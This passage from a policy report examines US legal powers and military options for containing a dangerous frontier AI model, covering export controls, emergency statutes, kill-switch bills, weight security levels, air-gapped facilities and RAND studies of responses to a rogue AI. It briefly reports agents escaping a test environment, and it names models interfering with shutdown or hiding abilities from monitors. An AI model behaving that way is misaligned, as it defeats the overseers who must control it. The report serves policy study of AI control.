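One White House official told the Post that officials at the Pentagon, the NSA and the CIA pushed for export controls after the dispute over the Mythos access list, while others in the administration urged caution. Herrera and Nolan also say the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, but they cite the Post, so their account is not independent confirmation.

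Civilian officials made all the publicly known decisions. Bessent received the warning, officials asked Trump to authorise the controls, and Lutnick issued the letter. The Post's sources said Lutnick had been largely sidelined from the debate over Mythos and became involved because his department issues export controls. Anthropic switched off its own models, and no published account describes the armed forces or the NSA enforcing the order.

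The NSA also used Mythos 5, and parts of the agency had lost access by 23 June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That report links the loss to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, so the export order may not have been the cause.

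## Which legal powers could be used to contain a model?

No US statute clearly lets the government order a company to stop training a model or hand over its weights. Officials would have to adapt laws that Congress wrote for exports, wartime production, telephone networks and nuclear secrets. Some of these laws work within hours, as the June order against Anthropic showed, but each covers only part of the problem.

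The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) rated export controls, the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers as particularly promising, and one of the President's powers over communications as less promising. Its ratings were for overseeing AI in general, though, and a law that supports regular reporting may be little use in an emergency.

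### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the licensing power it apparently used in June. An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, and a wilful violation can be punished by up to 20 years in prison.

A January 2025 rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The Trump administration rescinded that rule but left the Act intact, so the department could still write to a single company.

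How far the power reaches depends on what counts as the export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the model's weights the clearest fit. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses the model online, so controlling them alone would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. The department could arguably also control dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items.

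Remote use of the model is the most doubtful case. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online, and in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to change that. In November, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a related loophole, which had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. That rule concerns chips, but it suggests that the department won't always wait for Congress before regulating remote use.

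A company that sued would start at a disadvantage, because the Act exempts export decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary. The company could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The bigger gap in the export rules is purely domestic development. A developer whose American employees train a model on servers in Texas is not exporting anything. The rules also generally exclude already published material, so they would do little to contain models with open weights.

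### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and give them priority, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Presidents have delegated much of this authority to departments, and the Pentagon routinely uses it to have its own orders filled before others.

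These powers exist mainly to get things made, so they are awkward to use for stopping something. Officials might be able to interrupt a training run by placing a priority order for time on the data centre's chips. But they would need a real defence use for the chips, and a judge might not accept an order whose only purpose was to interrupt the run.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) also lets the President demand reports, inspect property and take sworn testimony. President Biden relied on this power for his reporting rule. Officials could use it to find out how a developer guards its weights, but not to take the weights away if the protection is poor. An analysis in Lawfare doubted that the DPA could provide a stable basis even for government review of models.

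The original Act also let the government requisition property. Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. An older seizure law, 50 U.S.C. 3816, still lets the President take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods, but its purpose, like the Act's, is to obtain production.

Most of the DPA is temporary. It lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025, and Congress then renewed it until September 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap funding law signed that month runs to 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of the accompanying extensions, gives the DPA the same expiry date. A pending bill would renew the DPA for five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense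 Production Act* (2025) lists a few provisions as permanent, but the powers to set priorities and demand information are not among them. The President would have neither power if an AI emergency occurred during a lapse.

### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the President can declare a national emergency and then block transactions or freeze property. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the property must involve some foreign interest. The Act would fit well if a company linked to a hostile government were about to buy a model's weights. An American developer's foreign investors might also count as a foreign interest, but the President would struggle to argue that a danger arising in a Californian data centre came largely from abroad.

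Congress also exempted "information or informational materials", such as books, films and photographs, in any format. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer would argue that a model's weights are information too. The government could answer that weights operate a machine and nobody reads or watches them. It could also point out that the exemption doesn't cover some exports already controlled to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism.

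No court has settled how the exemption applies to model weights. Lawfare's analysis dismissed both IEEPA and the communications law discussed below as a basis for reviewing American companies' models, because courts would probably reject such a stretched reading of either law.

### Secrecy orders and nuclear data

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent and Trademark Office can forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention if a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. Officials have used such orders against cryptographers. But the office normally sees an invention only when someone applies for a patent, and a developer can instead keep its weights and training methods as trade secrets. An order also would not stop the company from using the model.

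The Atomic Energy Act gives the government a stronger power over nuclear weapon designs, which it treats as "restricted data" from the moment they are created. The Attorney General can ask a court to forbid their disclosure. If a model produced a workable bomb design, the Act would probably be the government's best argument for keeping the model from the public. This argument is vulnerable because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the "born secret" doctrine is compatible with free speech. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the government dropped the *Progressive* case of 1979 before the Court could rule.

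It is also unclear whether the weights themselves would be restricted data, because a model may be able to work out a bomb design from ordinary physics, when asked the right questions, without containing a written one. The Act provides no power to contain a model whose only dangerous capabilities are in hacking or biology.

### The wartime power over communications

Section 606 of Title 47, part of the Communications Act of 1934, lets the President close any facility for wire communication, have its equipment removed or put it under government control after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The government must compensate the owner. Section 606(c) applies in a wider range of national emergencies but covers radio stations and certain other transmitting devices rather than wire facilities.

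A data centre sends and receives data by cable, so government lawyers could argue that it is a communication facility. A judge might well respond that its main business is computing. The law applies more clearly to the cables themselves, and cutting them could stop a model from reaching the internet. However, a training run can continue inside a disconnected building, and the President would still have to proclaim a threat of war based on a test result.

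### Search, seizure and injunction

A search warrant is a more conventional route. A judge can issue one within hours if the FBI shows probable cause to believe that a place contains evidence of a crime, its proceeds or the tools for committing one. But nobody has committed a crime in the opening case.

If the model breaks into a real company, however, the FBI could seek a warrant for the developer's logs and perhaps a copy of the model, even if the developer were not a suspect. Taking a copy would preserve the evidence but would not stop the original from running.

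Warrants could be more useful against a model that had escaped. In 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete malicious code from hundreds of private servers without asking their owners first. A similar warrant might let agents delete copies of a model from hacked computers, if they could find the copies.

A judge can also grant a temporary restraining order on the day it is requested, if necessary before hearing from the other side. The order usually lasts up to 14 days. But the government still needs an underlying legal claim, and the fact that a model is dangerous is not one. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets judges issue orders in support of their existing authority, and in 2016 the Justice Department used it to try to make Apple help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the request after getting into the phone another way, so the dispute did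 not settle how much help a technology company has to give.

### Can soldiers enforce any of this?

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an Act of Congress expressly allows it. Soldiers therefore can't normally search a data centre or detain its staff. The military can still lend equipment and expert advice to civilian police, and the Act does not prevent it from protecting its own networks. If a model were attacking Pentagon systems, the government would describe its response as defence and might well win that argument, but the argument would be much less convincing if the model had not attacked anyone.

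The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It lets the President use troops against a rebellion, or when unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Judges have traditionally given him wide latitude to decide whether these conditions exist. But a developer that refuses a non-binding request is not obstructing any law. The Act would fit better if a court had ordered a shutdown and armed guards were keeping federal marshals out of the building. It is about people who resist authority, so it would fit poorly if a model attacked power grids on its own.

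Under the Pentagon's Directive 3025.18, on aiding civil authorities, a local commander can respond to a civil authority's request without waiting for higher approval when there is an urgent need to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage. If an AI agent disabled a city's hospitals, a nearby base could send medics, generators and perhaps technicians. The commander couldn't use this authority to compel civilians, for example by ordering a data centre to switch off.

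Section 282 of Title 10 covers emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction. The Attorney General must request military help, and both the Attorney General and the Defense Secretary must agree that such an emergency exists. Military specialists can then operate equipment to contain or disable the weapon. They cannot make arrests or search for evidence unless this is necessary to protect life immediately and civilian officers cannot do it.

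This law could matter if someone used a model's advice to build a biological weapon. Soldiers could help contain the pathogen, but the model would be somewhere else and would have supplied instructions, which the statute does not obviously treat as a weapon. These military exceptions therefore apply to an AI emergency mainly when it has led to a more familiar kind of emergency, such as an armed standoff or a biological attack.

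### Constitutional limits

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do so. Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He argued that a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants, and somewhere in between when Congress has been silent.

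A developer would argue that seizing its model falls into the weakest category, because Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953. The government would answer that nobody in 1953 had AI in mind, so Congress has merely been silent. This is a fair point, and the steel companies had stronger evidence that Congress opposed seizure, because it had considered and rejected a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947. But if Congress has been silent, the President's authority is still uncertain, and he would need a convincing source for it.

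Apart from a brief interruption, Truman's government held the steel mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against it. A President who expected to lose in court might still decide that eight weeks was long enough to contain a model.

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, which would probably help a developer that had kept its weights secret. The developer would usually have to sue for the money afterwards, so the clause makes a seizure expensive but doesn't prevent it. The government might owe less if it destroyed the weights instead. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court refused compensation for oil facilities that the Army had blown up to stop advancing Japanese forces from using them. But that case concerned destruction on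 a battlefield, and a court might not extend it to a data centre in peacetime.

Free speech arguments depend on what the government tries to stop. Appeals courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. Weights are billions of numbers that no one can read in that way, so the claim is weaker for them. A ban on publishing weights would still look more like censorship than an order to pause training, which mainly restricts the use of machines. Shutting down a public chatbot would also raise the question of whether its answers are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to say, at that early stage of the case, that a chatbot's answers were protected.

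The TikTok cases suggest that government action to contain a model would be much more likely to survive in court if Congress had passed a law for that purpose. The government lost in court in 2020 when it relied on emergency powers to restrict the app. It won unanimously in the Supreme Court in January 2025, after Congress had passed a law aimed specifically at apps controlled by foreign adversaries.

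### A worked example: stopping a training run tonight

Suppose the President learns at 6 pm that the company in the opening case is training an even more capable model. He wants the run stopped tonight and the weights secured, but the company refuses. The company is American and has broken no law. The model is dangerous because it is skilled at hacking, but it has never acted outside its tests.

| Power | Could officials use it tonight? | Would it stop the run? | Would it secure the weights? | Main weakness in court |
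|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter | Yes | Only if the company can't continue without its foreign staff | It would bar transfers abroad or to foreign nationals | Little, if it covers only the weights |
| DPA priority order for computing power | Possibly, with preparation | Yes, if it displaces the run | No | Officials need a real defence use for the chips |
| IEEPA | Yes, after an emergency declaration | Doubtful | It might block a sale to a foreign buyer | The threat is domestic, and weights may be exempt information |
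| Invention Secrecy Act | No, unless the company has applied for a patent | No | It would only forbid disclosure | There is probably no application |
| Atomic Energy Act | No | No | No | The danger is not nuclear |
| Section 606 | Only after proclaiming a threat of war | Probably not | It could cut the building off from the internet | A data centre may not be a communication facility |
| Warrant or restraining order | Yes, if a judge agrees | A restraining order could | A warrant could | There is no crime or other legal violation to base it on |
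| Seizure on the President's own authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | *Youngstown* |

The export letter is the quickest lawful measure. The Commerce Department could send one this evening, and the company would risk prosecution if it ignored it. But the letter would achieve less than the June order, which worked by forcing Anthropic to cut off customers. An unreleased model has no customers, and the letter would not stop American engineers from continuing the run overnight.

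The safest measure would be a court order backed by evidence of a crime, but the government has no such evidence. The safest remaining option is probably an export letter that covers only the model's weights, although it also does the least to solve the President's problem.

None of these powers lets the government order a law-abiding American company to stop developing a model on its own computers and place the weights under guard. Government lawyers would probably suggest combining partial measures, which could include sending the export letter, using the DPA to demand details of the company's security, and persuading the company to pause development for a few days while officials examine the model. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a short pause would cost money but need not destroy any work.

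If the President sent federal agents to take over the data centre, he would have control of it that night, but the company's lawyers would be in court by morning with *Youngstown* as a precedent in their favour. Using soldiers would probably also violate the Posse Comitatus Act.

If the model had already broken into a hospital's computers, the FBI could ask for a warrant, and prosecutors could argue that executives who knowingly kept the model running were taking part in computer crime. That argument is far from certain to succeed, because US hacking law generally requires intent, but it would give a judge a recognised legal claim to consider when asked for a short restraining order.

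### Bills that would create a shutdown power

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, an explicit power to shut down AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The draft text sets out a process:

1. Large developers must maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down.
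2. A developer reports a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.
3. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, the Secretary can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.
4. The company preserves the weights, warns users and confirms that it has complied. CISA then checks.
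5. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. Covered incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or unintentionally killing at least 10 people or causing $100 million of damage.

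The bill would not help the President in the worked example, because it covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and companies that already earn at least $500 million a year from technology they offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and used an unreleased model. The draft would let CISA revise the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, but not the definition of an incident.

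Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but leave the company to decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate on 16 September. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could cover ordinary uses such as medical software. A switch that only the developer controls would help if a model malfunctioned, but not if the developer refused to use it.

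Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that Senate negotiators discussed letting the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators also considered letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products.

Anthropic has circulated a stricter version in a draft bill, which Politico obtained. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or escape from its developer's control.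 No other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a rule that would have made the June order much harder to issue. But a judge can act within hours, and requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from an official with a grudge. The high threshold is a more serious drawback. In the worked example, officials know the model is good at hacking but would struggle to prove that a disaster is imminent while the model remains on the company's servers.

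Only one of these proposals, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, clearly covers training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would permanently ban AI that could outperform people at most intellectual tasks or escape human control, and would require government permission to develop other advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The government could also confiscate assets connected with violations. The act would give the President nearly what he wanted, but it would also create a licensing system for the whole frontier industry.

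The bills introduced so far will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers but lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI.

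## What could the armed forces do to contain a model?

The armed forces could help guard a model, disconnect it from outside networks or destroy the computers that hold it. In the opening case, the unreleased model is on the company's own servers, so locking the building and disconnecting the network might be enough. But none of these measures contains the model if a copy exists elsewhere. For example, a thief who had already copied the weights could still run the model even if the Air Force destroyed the data centre.

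Officials would therefore need an inventory before anything else. A developer may keep backups, working copies for its researchers and versions saved during training, and a cloud company that hosts the model may hold more. What the government can achieve depends on where the copies are:

| Where the weights are | What containment at the developer's sites would achieve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
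| Only at the developer's sites | It could stop all use of the model | The staff's knowledge of how to build another |
| Stolen by criminals or a foreign government | It would protect newer versions | The thief's copy, probably hidden and possibly on a military network |
| Published for anyone to download | Almost nothing | A large number of copies, most of them held lawfully |
| Copied by the model itself to outside computers | It would cut off one source of further copies | An unknown number of copies, which might keep spreading |

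The measures below run from mildest to most drastic. Each is described as if the government had legal authority for it, although it often would not.

### Security help and staff vetting

The government can do the most good before anyone steals a model. The NSA could tell a developer which foreign groups are trying to break in, and military hackers could test the developer's defences with its permission. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA run practice attacks on important AI systems every three months, because commercial testers cannot fully imitate a foreign intelligence service.

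The "Level 5" in that title comes from a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the US research organisation RAND. It ranks a developer's security by the attackers it could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals looking for an easy target.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, which mostly belong to states.
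- **SL5:** most of the operations to which the very best of those organisations give top priority.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with developers and government specialists, published a first draft standard for the highest level in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

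Developers are well short of this. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, estimated in the talk *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put them at roughly SL3, with some SL4 measures. Both are outsiders' estimates, not audits, but they agree that a determined foreign intelligence service could probably get a model's weights.

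In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, an unauthorised group reportedly managed to use the restricted Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. This was a much less serious security failure than the theft of the model's weights would have been.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and chips with new protections take years to plan, so a company that discovers a dangerous capability can't get this level of security right away.

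Staff vetting is also difficult. The draft standard sorts employees into five groups by how much damage they could do, with checks that range from a basic background review to interviews with the employee and their referees. It also requires two people to approve critical operations on the weights. But Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private company can vet people well enough to stop a foreign state, or whether the government must take part.

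Government clearances would be an awkward substitute. Thiergart argued in her talk that the process is too slow for the industry, and that many technical staff are not US citizens and would be impossible to replace. A developer that lost those people might become more secure but less able to understand its own model. Senate bill S. 5601 takes a milder approach. Vincent reports that, alongside its reporting duties, the bill would have the Defense Secretary write voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

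Better security also does nothing to stop the company itself from releasing the model.

### Officials stationed at the developer

The government could go further and place a small team inside the company, perhaps an NSA specialist, a CAISSI evaluator and a security officer. If they were allowed to see test results, access logs and the inventory of model copies, they could confirm that engineers had cut off access when managers said they had. They could also raise the alarm within hours. OpenAI withheld news of the Australian Medicare breach for weeks, which an official inside the company would have had no reason to do.

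A presidential memo of June 2026 takes a small step in this direction by directing the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). These relationships would give officials someone to call, but officials would still depend on the companies to tell them that something had happened.

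A resident team has limits too. Without a contract or a new law, the company could refuse to admit it or send it home after an argument. Its members would see only the systems the company opened to them. CAISSI is already short of staff, and anyone skilled enough to do this job well could probably earn far more working for the developer. The team also couldn't stop a training run on its own authority, so it would have to persuade the managers to stop it or call an agency that could order them to.

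### Moving the weights to a classified, disconnected facility

The next step is to move the model off the company's ordinary computers. Such proposals usually call for an "air-gapped" facility, whose network has no connection to any outside network. In the draft SL5 standard, the model's weights sit in an inner enclave that runs only approved software and physically limits how much data can leave. The surrounding building follows the rules for rooms that hold the most secret intelligence.

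To move the model, engineers would copy its weights onto encrypted storage, take it to the facility under guard, check that the copy worked and then erase every other copy. The erasure is essential because, until then, the move has only added another copy.

The weights are far easier to protect in storage than in use. If officials want nobody to run the model, they can put the storage in a vault. But under Executive Order 14409 they would want to use a covered model to find flaws in critical software, which requires a secure building full of advanced chips. Nevo warns that no existing facility could both support full use of a frontier model and protect it from a determined attack by the most capable states.

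He proposes that the Pentagon or the Energy Department build small pilot sites that can run a model but not train one from scratch. These could serve as "emergency" facilities for models found after training to need much stronger protection, which is almost exactly the situation in the opening case. Full-scale sites would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

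Moving the engineers to a remote data centre would be harder than moving the model's weights. Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would agree to live beside one. She also expects that the strict separation of information usual in secret programmes would slow research too much for a company with competitors. If the engineers stayed behind, the government would have custody of a model that few of its own staff understood.

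Taking custody of the weights also does not contain the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. The company could train a similar model, and so could a rival that hired its staff.

An air gap might also fail against the model. The draft SL5 standard treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, but leaves defences specific to that threat to later versions. Thiergart believes that no design could contain an AI far more capable than humans forever, although strong containment could give people time to find a better solution. Today's models are easier to contain, but ordinary isolation has already failed once, in July, when agents that started inside an OpenAI test environment broke into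 Hugging Face.

### Cutting the network or the power

If the model is misbehaving now, there may be no time to move anything. Cutting the data centre's network connections would stop customers from using the model and prevent it from reaching computers elsewhere. This is also easy to reverse, so it is a sensible first step when officials are unsure how serious the problem is. But a training run could continue inside the building, and so could anything the model was doing to machines there.

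Cutting the power also stops the computing, but the weights stay in storage and will work again when the electricity returns. Someone therefore has to guard the building and decide what happens next.

Both measures require officials to know which data centres the model is using. They also need the operator's help, since operators design data centres to keep running through failures. The company's engineers could usually act faster and more precisely than soldiers, so the military would matter mainly if those engineers refused or had lost control of their equipment.

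The main drawback of a shutdown is the harm to other people. A large data centre may also run software for hospitals, banks or government offices, and shutting down the whole site would cut them off without warning. Even so, this may be the best option when officials know where the model is. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) suggests that authorities with specific targets would probably do better to cut power to a group of data centres, or even a region, than to try anything more extreme.

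### Cyber operations against copies elsewhere

Once a copy of the model has left the developer's computers, the FBI would do most of the searching inside the United States, acting under a warrant. Abroad, Cyber Command could try to break into the machines holding copies and disable them.

US Cyber Command asked for $138 million for AI in cyber operations in the 2027 financial year, up from $5 million the year before (Jamison, 2026, *CYBERCOM Seeks Funding Increase for AI-Driven Operations*). The planned uses include malware analysis and finding targets. Both could help in a hunt for stolen weights, but that is not their stated purpose, and Jamison's summary does not mention escaped models.

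An operation like this works best against a few copies in known places. Suppose a criminal gang has stolen the weights and runs them on rented servers in two countries. Cyber Command, or preferably the local police, might shut down the servers in a night, but nobody could prove that the gang had not kept another copy offline. If the thief were a foreign intelligence service, the copy would probably be on a well-defended government network, and breaking in could start a confrontation. The approach is pointless against published weights, because thousands of people might have downloaded them legally.

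### Physical destruction

The government would rarely need to blow up a domestic data centre. If soldiers or police control the building, engineers can erase the weights, which is safer and just as permanent. Explosives would make sense only if the authorities could not get in or no longer trusted any of the equipment inside. Blowing up the building would also destroy the evidence of what the model had done, which investigators would need in order to find other copies.

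Abroad, the same act would be an attack on another country. It would probably kill workers at the site, and the other government might respond with force. The attacker also couldn't be sure it had succeeded, because the target might have kept a backup at a second site. If the country were friendly, it would be better to ask its government to have the machines switched off.

Strikes also become less useful as copies of the model multiply. Vermeer considered attacking power and computing infrastructure worldwide in response to a rogue AI, but set the idea aside after an initial look because it would be hard to carry out on that scale.

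### RAND's study of last resorts

Vermeer mainly considers a much worse case than the one in this report's opening. He imagines a hostile AI that has spread around the world and threatens the survival of the US government or humanity. He examines three responses that the United States could in theory carry out alone, quickly and with global reach.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody could know beforehand how much equipment would fail, and the loss of electricity might harm people more than it disrupted the AI. The detonations would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack,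 and other nuclear powers might respond with their own. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

The second is a global internet shutdown, which would aim to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The internet has no central switch. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, many of them outside American control. A partial shutdown could slow the AI down, but it would also disrupt finance, emergency services, industrial equipment and the military. It would not delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to organise the rest of the response without the internet.

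The third option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue model. Some would compete with it for computing power, while others would find and remove its copies. This would be more precise than the other two options, but no proven versions of these tools exist yet. They would also have to spread through other people's computers, so they could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer's paper is a preliminary analysis by one researcher, and he deliberately left out local measures such as disconnecting a data centre. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread widely. That pessimism is a strong reason to act while a model is still in one building, when much less drastic measures can work.

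### How officials behaved in exercises

RAND has also tested how people might make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players took the parts of senior officials who advise the President on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

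In the first half, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

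Much of the discussion was about who had carried out the attack. If China was responsible, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so wrongly blaming China in the first week might have made an enemy of the country whose help they needed.

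The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to switch off only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government had the means. It would need to know which systems were in use and have arrangements with the many companies that made and ran them.

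In the second half, every group wanted to counterattack the AI, but none was sure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, the option Vermeer found so unattractive. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so far. They asked for a plan written in advance, rules of engagement for this kind of opponent, and people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar model, most of whom, they noted, work for AI companies.

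These exercises are better evidence of what decision-makers would ask for than of what would work. Current and former US officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and one of the four runs had a single official among 12 players. The players had no preparation, and the organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs. The scenario also began after containment had failed, so it cannot show how the same people would treat a company that reported a dangerous model still on its own servers. In that case, they might be tempted to do too little.

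### What has the Pentagon planned?

No public Pentagon plan explains how the armed forces would contain a commercial model. The closest thing is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which the annual defence act for 2026 required the Defense Secretary to establish by 1 April 2026. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff jointly lead the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

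The committee has to forecast how AI might reach or approach artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It must also write a policy for the Pentagon's use of such systems, including ways for people to override them, and develop strategies against adversaries who use advanced AI. It meets at least every three months and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

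These duties do not quite cover the opening case. They deal with AI that the Pentagon or its enemies use, but do not mention a dangerous model held by a law-abiding American company, or one that acts on nobody's behalf. The committee's named members all come from the Pentagon, but a workable plan would also need the Commerce Department, the FBI and CISA, which have the contacts and most of the legal powers. The committee could read its task broadly, and its January report should show whether it has.

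Two other sections of the 2026 act deal with protecting weights. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that these will apply to model weights and to the contractors that store them. Section 6601 requires the NSA's AI security centre to write guidance on preventing theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. Both would strengthen the mildest form of containment, though the Pentagon can impose its requirements only on companies that want its contracts.

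Proposals for the 2027 defence act would add a little. According to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*, the House Armed Services Committee's version would create a programme to track and fix incidents involving AI systems across the department. That could give the military useful practice with its own models. A much more ambitious June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) calls for an assessment of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop artificial general intelligence, including its chain of command and emergency planning. Such a project would build the model inside a secure facility, so the military would not have to move it into one later.

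Separately from the defence bill, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### How would other countries react?

Containment can look like preparation for a race. If the Pentagon moved a powerful model into a guarded building with no outside network connection, China could not easily tell whether the Americans wanted to stop people from using it or to use it first. Keeping the facility secret would make it more believable that they wanted to use it first.

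Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this kind of fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks, and go as far as bombing data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they suggest that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities.

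The idea has some appeal because it doesn't require a treaty or much trust. A government only has to be worried enough about sabotage to hold back, even if it isn't certain the sabotage would succeed. The threat might also exist even if no one adopts it as a policy.

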